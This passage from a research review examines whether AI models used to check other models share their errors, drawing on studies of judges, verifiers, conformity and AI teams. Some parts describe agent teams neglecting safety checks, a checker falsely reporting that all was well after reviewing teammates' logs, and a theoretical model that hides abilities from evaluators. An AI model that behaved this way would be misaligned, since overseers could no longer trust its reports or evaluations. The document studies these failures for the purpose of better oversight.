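How severe the change is can matter as much as its type. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalyzed the benchmark after arranging 65 kinds and levels of distortion by how much they harmed people's performance:

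difficulty score = (average logit accuracy on altered images − average on ordinary images) / standard deviation on ordinary images

The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and a more negative score means a harder set of images. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, the older standard design, made errors more like people's than vision transformers did. Under severe distortion, the order reversed, and for heavily blurred or noisy images the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell close to zero. Models trained on both images and text ranked high at both levels of distortion.

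The overlap between people's errors also changed with the level of distortion. When the distortion was moderate, people tended to fail on the same images and often chose the same wrong answer. When it was severe, both tendencies weakened, but the tendency to choose the same wrong answer weakened faster. At the most extreme levels, people could only guess, and similarity scores were almost uninformative. Averaging over all levels would hide these changes, and mixing easy and hard images could also inflate error consistency.

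These comparisons show that a similarity ranking can reverse as data become harder, but they compare people with models, and the same might not be true of comparisons between two models.

Evaluators also need to know whether their "unfamiliar" data are unfamiliar to the models. Older tests add blur, noise or compression to photographs, but all of these already appear in the training data of models that learn from images across the web. *LAION-C* addresses this problem with six artificial distortions, which include replacing parts of a picture with tiles of similar color and covering it with small patches of other pictures. The standard deviation of models' scores was about 27 points on these distortions, compared with about 10 on older tests. Two models that look equally robust to blur may therefore have had similar exposure to it in training, and may differ on a distortion that neither was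 trained on. The problem is harder for language models, because developers rarely disclose their training text, which may include public tests.

### What to measure on the new data

A joint failure rate from a familiar test is a sound estimate for more items from the same source. For items from other sources, it is only a starting guess and may be too high or too low. The BERT runs shared fewer errors on some new items than their test results suggested, whereas classifiers that share a shortcut will fail together far more often than theirs suggest. Comparisons between pairs of models may carry over somewhat better, as they did in part for ResNet-50. Kuai and colleagues' dependence scores also kept some predictive value when they moved from multiple-choice questions to mathematics, but Gorbett and colleagues' detectors of shared errors did much worse on unseen datasets.

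The simplest check is to run both models on unlabeled examples of the new data and count how often they disagree. If each question has a single right answer, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. In the worked example, the models disagree on 22% of the new questions, so their average error rate must be at least 11%. The true rate is 26%. A rise in disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low rate doesn't rule out frequent errors, because two models that share a shortcut will rarely disagree.

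With several models, a user can also check whether agreement between models on the old data is linearly related to their agreement on the new data. A poor fit is a reason not to extrapolate from the old data, but a good fit is weaker evidence that extrapolating is safe, especially if the models are copies of one base model or may rely on the same misleading cue.

Measuring how often the models fail together requires labels, but a modest number may be enough. The most useful items to label are those on which the models agree, because nobody would otherwise look at them. In the example, a reviewer who labeled 200 randomly chosen matching answers from the new data would expect to find about 37 errors. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 14% to 24%, which excludes the 6.5% measured on familiar data. Multiplying the share of matching answers that are wrong by the agreement rate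 gives the rate at which both models make the same mistake. To calculate the conditional miss rate, the reviewer must also label a sample of the disagreements to see which model was wrong.

A random sample may contain few cases in which a shortcut fails, so an evaluator who suspects a shortcut should write items that break it, like those in HANS. Published tests can supply some of these items, but Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one test of spurious correlations could do poorly on another. They recommend the test that most resembles the user's own problem. For two models that will review insurance claims, the evaluator would look for a test with claims in which the usual warning signs point to the wrong decision.

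## Whether less similar models make better checkers

As a rule of thumb, many users choose a checker that is unlike the model it will check. Several experiments bear on this rule. In some, one model judges or teaches another, and researchers measure how similar the two are. Others compare a model's review of its own work with a different model's review.

### Judges give similar models higher scores

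Goel and colleagues had nine open-weight models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question twice, once with the options and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model with CAPA, a measure of agreement that corrects for the two models' accuracies. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key.

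Every judge approved a larger share of answers from models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and approval rate. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

Part of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models should receive high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and remained significant for all nine. Similarity therefore accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy does not explain.

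This doesn't show that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem. Their control for accuracy is also imperfect, because it uses multiple-choice answers while the judges scored free-text answers. If a model resembles the judge and also writes better free-text answers than its multiple-choice score suggests, the analysis will attribute the effect of those better answers to similarity.

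The result can also occur without favoritism. A judge that works out its own answer and approves any answer that matches will overrate models that share its errors, as B does when it grades A. The average score also combines approvals of right and wrong answers, but only approvals of wrong answers are missed mistakes.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) examines only approvals of wrong answers, using questions about medical images. It hides which model wrote each answer and adjusts for how lenient each verifier is and how easily verifiers accept each model's errors. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. But a model's own errors tend to be on questions it can't solve, and it may judge any answer to those questions badly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its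 votes for wrong answers from an equally capable model.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which also concerns medicine, concealing the author's name removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers. The rest may come from a shared style or from shared views about what counts as good evidence.

### Students gain more from dissimilar supervisors

Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker model (the supervisor) and ends up more accurate than it. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained each pair on 15 language tasks.

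| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student gained more when it was less similar to the supervisor at the start, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still significant but means that similarity accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

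Goel and colleagues attribute the gain partly to complementary knowledge, meaning that the supervisor has knowledge the student lacks. They looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. A student trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% of these right. They attribute all of that 42% to the supervisor's knowledge, which is too strong, because two training runs of the same model will differ on some questions anyway.

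The correlation could also arise because a student that starts out badly on a task has more room to improve and gives partly random answers, which resemble the supervisor's less. Controlling for the accuracy gap doesn't rule this out, since the same gap can occur at high or low accuracy.

Theory partly supports the idea that difference helps. In the mathematical model of *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), the student gains more when it is less similar to the teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the kind of difference matters. If the student filters out a supervisor's large errors and inherits its tiny ones, the supervisor's labels are more useful than one would expect from its accuracy. With other kinds of errors, the same amount of training can make the student worse.

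How well a model teaches another is only a rough guide to how well it checks another's work. A student can average out a supervisor's scattered mistakes over many labels, but an error that a reviewer misses stays in the work.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a checker improves the answers that a user accepts:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

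Suppose model A is the solver, the model that answers the questions, and model B accepts each answer that matches its own. B accepts 904 answers, of which 880 are right. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is therefore 97.3%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points over A's accuracy. The gain would be 9.8 points if the two models' errors were unrelated, and zero if B were an exact copy of A.

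Lu and colleagues mean the gain to predict how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In 144 pairings with up to ten attempts per question, it did predict which pairs improved most. But it can greatly overstate the improvement, so it is safer to read as a description of the accepted answers. Suppose a solver always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, and a verifier accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. Precision is 91%, a gain of 41 points, but accuracy stays at 50% because retrying the questions the solver gets wrong only produces more wrong answers.

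The study covered 37 open-weight models and nine tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other families. Verifiers that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. One likely reason for the small gains from self-checking is that newer models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

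Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by comparing embeddings of two models' solutions to the same problems. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and gains were smaller when the solutions were more alike. Within families, verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more alike, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

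These are the most direct results in favor of dissimilar checkers, but they don't separate the effect of dissimilarity from that of ability. The gain can never exceed the solver's error rate, so a strong model that checks itself has little room to improve. Some of the solvers it checks in other families are much weaker, and they make more errors, which are usually easier to catch. Two accurate models will also write similar solutions partly because both are right. The study also counts its DeepSeek models as a separate family from Qwen, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. If shared ancestry makes checking worse, this grouping would hide some of the effect.

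Gains were also larger for school mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about facts. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but checking a fact usually requires knowing it.

### The same model in a fresh session

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, consisting of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for 150 in all. Four of the ten test conditions used the same prompt, which contained the work but not the original request:

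| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

F1 combines the other two columns into one score. Claude scored nearly as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro and higher than the cheaper Gemini model. Its difference from GPT-5.4 was not significant. Claude scored best of all on code (40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4) but much worse than GPT-5.4 on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%).

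A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found more errors than two Claude reviews. In one run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, for a total of 85 different errors (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%), which is significantly fewer. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model.

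Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected if their misses were unrelated. GPT-5.4 missed 69% of the errors Claude missed. Across all runs, two Claude reviews shared 52% of their combined findings, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%, so changing the model altered the findings only a little more than running Claude again.

The data have serious weaknesses. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison of paired reviews and the count of shared misses both rely on the best run. An unaudited program matched findings to errors partly by Korean keywords, which may have lowered Claude's scores because many of its reviews were in English. But the planted errors may have favored Claude. According to the run logs, Claude planted them itself, so it knew how to make each one on purpose. The experiment did not test the mistakes Claude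 makes without noticing, where another model should be most useful.

*VeriHarness* (2026) suggests several reasons a model can usefully check its own output. Without a second model, it can compare attempts that disagree, focus on one claim at a time, look up or recalculate a disputed value, and follow a checklist built from earlier failures.

### Competence against difference

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, which could be the original draft. The table gives the share of final programs that passed all tests:

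| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Of the two mixed pairs, only the one with the stronger reviewer beat self-review. If difference between the models mattered most, both would have. Of GPT-5.5's 33 failed drafts, Claude repaired 26 and GPT-5.5 repaired 21. Each reviewer repaired only 3 of Claude's 10 failures, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, while Claude broke 3. The results come from one pair of models, and because reviewers had to return a program, a mistaken objection could easily break a working one.

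The formula for the conditional miss rate shows how much difference a weaker checker needs to make up for its errors. B is wrong on 5% of items, has an error correlation of 0.38 with A, and misses 30% of A's errors. Another checker would miss the same share with any of these combinations:

| Checker's error rate | Error correlation with A |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0 |

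In the studies that compared pairs within and across families, the error correlation was typically 0.02 to 0.07 lower for models from different families. A reduction of 0.05 would lower B's miss rate from 30% to 27%, but a rise in B's error rate from 5% to about 6% would cancel the benefit. A less similar checker is therefore worth choosing when the candidates are nearly equal in ability, but rarely when it is noticeably weaker.

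The balance may vary by task. In Gorbett and Jana's tests, the rank correlation between a checker's accuracy advantage and how well it detected errors was 0.12 on MMLU and 0.63 on TriviaQA.

Sometimes no available model checks well enough for the choice of checker to matter much. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review code changes that the same ten models had written. For every wrong change, the reviewers also saw a correct one by the same model for the same request. Seven reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. These were hard cases, because the models that wrote the code had already tested it and judged that it worked. It helped more to run hidden tests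 and tell the model that wrote the code only that its work had failed. When models got one such message and one chance to repair the work after each failure, the share of 20-step projects that ended correctly rose from 51% to 59%.

### Separate developers and organizations

A company that can't measure shared errors may settle for a reviewer from another developer or an outside organization. The software standard IEEE 1012 defines independent verification as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that such separation no longer implies independent failures. Two organizations can meet all three requirements while using the same model, or different models that were trained on the same public code.

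Ghanem lists six things that two checks may share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, tools and prompts, method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but probably not most of the data. Using a conventional program that scans code for known faults changes the method of checking. Such a program doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it detects only the faults it was built to find.

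Organizational separation remains useful for human reviewers, for whom the standard was written. For models, Ghanem argues that independence belongs to a pair, since the same checker may share one model's errors and not another's. He proposes measuring it as a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = miss rate on the author's own faults / miss rate on faults planted independently

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is especially bad at catching this author's faults. Ghanem hypothesizes that vendor labels predict the ratio poorly, but reports no experiment. The small effect of family on error correlation supports this hypothesis, while the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across families count somewhat against it.

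The ratio will exceed 1 for any checker if the author's faults are subtler than the planted ones. A lower ratio also doesn't mean a better checker. One that misses 10% of the author's faults and 5% of the planted ones has a ratio of 2, while one that misses 60% of both has a ratio of 1 and is far worse.

### Testing candidate checkers

A user can avoid relying on any of these stand-ins by testing the candidates on the author model's work:

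1. Collect outputs that the author model got wrong, along with correct outputs for the same tasks, as Cuadron and Gupta did.
2. Plant known faults in other correct outputs, to cover serious faults that the author rarely makes. Neither the author model nor a candidate should choose them.
3. Give every candidate the same items, with the instructions and tools it will have in use, and don't reveal which items are faulty.
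4. For each type of fault, record how many faulty outputs each candidate accepts. Record separately how many correct outputs it rejects.

Suppose a user tests three candidates on 100 outputs of each kind:

| Candidate | Author's own faults missed | Planted faults missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author model, fresh session | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Strong model, other developer | 30 | 25 | 5 |
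| Weaker model, other developer | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The author model does as well as the strong outside model at catching planted faults, but does worse on its own faults. The weaker outside model is the most independent by Ghanem's ratio, but it misses as many of the author's faults as the strong one and rejects six times as many correct outputs. If 10% of the author's outputs are wrong in use, either outside model will let through 30 wrong outputs per 1,000 checked. The strong one will also reject 45 correct outputs, and the weaker one 270.

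The candidates see the same items, so the user can compare them on the items where only one of them failed. If the author model missed 26 of its own faults that the strong model caught, and the strong model missed 6 that the author model caught, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tests. A split of 15 to 10 could easily occur by chance, so 100 faults are too few to separate candidates that perform similarly. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

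The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after a rejection. In Cuadron and Gupta's projects, the author model could decide after a rejection that nothing needed changing. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the benefit of checking. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer rewrote the program directly, and GPT-5.5's mistaken changes to Claude's drafts did more harm than its repairs did good.

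## What errors measured separately leave out

If models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions separately, B might be right on 70 of the 100 that A gets wrong. In use, a model checking another's work often reads the other's answer before deciding, chooses how closely to look, and applies its own standard of what counts as a fault. Any of these can make it miss errors on questions that it answered correctly in the test. Models may also behave differently in a test than in use.

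### Seeing the other model's answer

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often 23 open-weight models give up a right answer when other models contradict them. Each model first answered alone. The researchers then repeated the question and told the model which wrong answer its peers had given. The table shows how often models switched from a right answer to the peers' wrong one. SimpleQA asks for short facts and has no answer options.

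| Peers' answers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one right peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

If B gave way to A as often as these models gave way to one wrong peer, it would miss about 38 of A's errors at the MMLU rate and 56 at the GPQA rate, instead of 30. The real figure could be higher, because A's own mistakes may be more tempting than the arbitrary wrong options used on MMLU and GPQA. It could also be lower, because some of the right answers that models gave up were lucky guesses. B might also drop some of its 20 mistaken objections after seeing A's answer, but Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that peers mislead models that start out right much more easily than they correct models that start out wrong.

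Telling a checker to stick to its answers can also make it correct fewer of its mistakes. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, the strongest published instruction raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of wrong answers they corrected by 15.3 points. Reasoning before answering improved both shares, but only in MMLU subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves. A simpler precaution is to record B's answer before B sees A's.

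Deference also depends on who a model is told its peers are. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer from seven unanimous peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 16.4% when the label named the model's own family, and 6.9% when it named GPT models. Only the drop with the GPT label was statistically significant. Reasoning lowered the unlabeled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of labels. A checker may therefore defer less to a model from another developer even if the two make the same errors. But the models were discounting outsiders rather than checking the answer, so they might also discount outsiders who are right.

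### Leaving the checking to others

A checker can also miss a fault because it never looks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. The single agent and the team always ran the same Claude model, so differences between models cannot explain the results.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on these data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, programs built by teams had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. But on a second task, recommending news without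 spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Another Claude model read the transcripts to find out what the agents had done. In the sepsis task, teams running Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all five models, single agents led teams by 24 points. Controlling for these three behaviors in a regression reduced the lead to 4 points, which was no longer significant. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

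This evidence is correlational, and the model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined an agent responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and a safety document that the manager wrote for the whole team.

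*Aligning AI Teams* measures the whole team's work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests a single checker that must review its teammates' logs for misconduct. With sixteen teammates, one model wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs, while the models Astra and Sol checked all sixteen logs every time. In control tests on coding tasks, frontier models reported the misconduct whenever they opened the altered log. A benchmark that showed the model every log would therefore not reveal this failure.

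### Noticing a fault and accepting it

Suppose model A leaves two unfavorable trials out of a report on a drug, and model B checks the report and approves it. If B has no information about the trials, the two models share a mistake, and a better-informed checker would catch it. If B has that information but treats the omission as acceptable in a short report, the models share a standard. A better-informed checker with the same standard would also approve the report, but an instruction to list every trial might solve the problem. An evaluator can distinguish the two cases by asking B separately whether the report covers all the trials and whether it is acceptable. The preference for similar models that Goel and colleagues measured in judges could come from either shared mistakes or shared standards.

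A checker may also have no way to report a fault it detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that rated an AI agent's conversations on three scales. Half of the 30 confirmed kinds of fault, including safety problems, did not fit any of the scales. The study therefore used the judge's free-text notes to separate faults the judge had missed from those it had detected but could not score.

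Reasoning may help models less on questions of standards, such as moral ones, than on questions of fact. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), models followed good and bad suggestions about equally often on moral questions but were more selective on factual ones. When GPT-4o could reason at length, it followed 56% of harmful suggestions that invoked moral authority, compared with 10% at baseline.

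### Similarity in values and conduct

Studies that compare models' value judgments item by item mostly find substantial agreement. On the ethics questions in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), chance-corrected agreement was 0.82 among models and 0.76 among people. The models relied on a different mix of moral grounds than people did, so reaching the same verdicts doesn't show that they share the same standards. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 among five frontier models on 100 scenarios, though it differed sharply between easy and hard scenarios. Agreement was lower in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), where Qwen 2.5's agreement with the other models was only 0.32 to 0.44.

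A model's developer makes some difference to which values it favors. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), models from the same developer made the same choice between values 77% of the time, compared with 72% for models from different developers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) also found that the values twelve frontier models prioritized differed systematically between model families.

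None of these studies tests whether models with similar values also make similar errors on knowledge benchmarks. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models have more similar preferences. More capable models also make more similar errors, so the two kinds of similarity probably rise together across models of very different ability, but that correlation would not help a user choose between two equally capable checkers.

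Models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on AgentHarm, which measures the share of a harmful task that an agent completes. The safety score is one minus that share.

| Model | GPQA accuracy | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 0.78 |
| Nova Pro | 46.9% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 0.39 |
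| Mistral Large | 44.0% | 0.24 |

The two Llama models have the same developer and size, but their safety scores are far apart. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether two models comply with the same requests. An agent can also score well because it is too incompetent to finish a harmful task.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful compliance request by request in 150 small models. The average correlation was 0.98 between models built from the same pretraining run, 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.78 between models from runs on different data. Sharing a base model mattered much more for harmful compliance than sharing training data.

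Models that behave similarly in one way may differ in another. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities, while three factors explained 77%. Two of the three, how strictly models refuse requests and how truthful they are, were almost unrelated. However, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found one general factor behind the alignment behaviors it tested, so whether similarity in one behavior extends to others seems to depend on which tests are used.

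*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) notes that the preferences researchers measure in models may not carry over into behavior. Testing a checker on examples of a particular fault is therefore a better way to find out whether it will object to that fault than asking about its values.

### When a model chooses how to behave in a test

Such a test still assumes that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyzes what an evaluator can infer without that assumption. The theory partitions inputs into groups whose members the evaluator cannot tell apart, so the evaluator has to treat all the inputs in a group alike.

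In Mahran's example, each input is a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge that reads only final answers sorts them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. It sends a model each solution in turn and accepts any reply with the same final answer. One can then add a second judge that reads only the reasoning.

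| What the model can read | First judge alone | Both judges together |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | Can pass all 20 | Can pass all 20 |
| Final answer only | Can pass all 20 | Fails at least 10 |
| Final answer only, and mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails at least 2 | Fails at least 11 |

A model that passes all 20 can distinguish everything the judge can, and possibly more. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model may not use every distinction it can make. If a model can read the reasoning but acts as though it can't, even the two judges together cannot tell it from a model that can't read it. Behavior can therefore show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, unless the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating.

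The result shows that models can behave this way, but not how often they do. The theory also assumes exact distinctions, and its strongest conclusions require testing every input. Neither is realistic for language models.

The theory also shows that adding a judge extends what the evaluation can detect only if the new judge can tell apart two cases that the existing judges confuse. A second judge that reads only final answers adds nothing here, even if another company built it.

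### Two test cases

Suppose A and B have unrelated errors on the benchmark and fail together on 5 of the 1,000 questions. In use, A leaves unfavorable results out of 40 reports. B notices 36 of the omissions but objects to only 2, because like A it considers the rest acceptable. By the user's standard, B's conditional miss rate is 95%, although its error rate on the benchmark is 5%. A more knowledgeable checker with the same standard might notice all 40 omissions and still object to only 2. If the user required reports to include unfavorable results, and B applied that rule to every omission it noticed, it would miss only the 4 it didn't notice.

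Now suppose A and B are copies of one model that always gives its most likely answer. On any test with identical inputs, their error consistency is 1 and each misses all of the other's errors. But in use, A answers from memory while B also sees the relevant document. If 60 of A's 100 errors come from not having the document and 40 from a misunderstanding that both copies share, B could catch up to 60. A fresh session with the same evidence as A would not catch those errors.

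*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much such evidence helps. Three judges looked for errors in generated text, with and without the source that the text had to be consistent with. Their balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The worst judge with the source did better than the best judge without it, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold.

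In one example, an assistant wrote that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it could also read the passages, one of which gave a price range, it flagged the answer. These experiments show that evidence helps a judge find errors, but they don't test whether a copy of the model that wrote the answer can catch a misunderstanding they share.

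### Which benchmark findings carry over

The arithmetic of joint failure applies to all these cases if evaluators run the models as they will run in use and count a failure whenever the checker accepts something the user would reject. Evaluators cannot reuse rates measured from separate answers. B's 30% miss rate is probably too low if B sees A's answer first, and it doesn't measure how often B would fail to open a log. A panel's effective number of votes, estimated from separate answers, will probably be too high if its members see one another's votes before deciding.

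The advice to choose an accurate checker only partly applies here. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, more accurate models deferred to wrong peers less often, though larger models did not. But the most capable model in *Aligning AI Teams* had the largest gap on the sepsis task, and how much a model knows does not determine which faults it will accept.

A low error correlation on knowledge questions does not establish that a checker has different standards, and neither does a different developer. Concealment especially limits what evaluators can conclude from good results. If two models let a fault through in a test, they failed whatever the cause, but if they let none through, evaluators still need other evidence that the models behave the same way in use.
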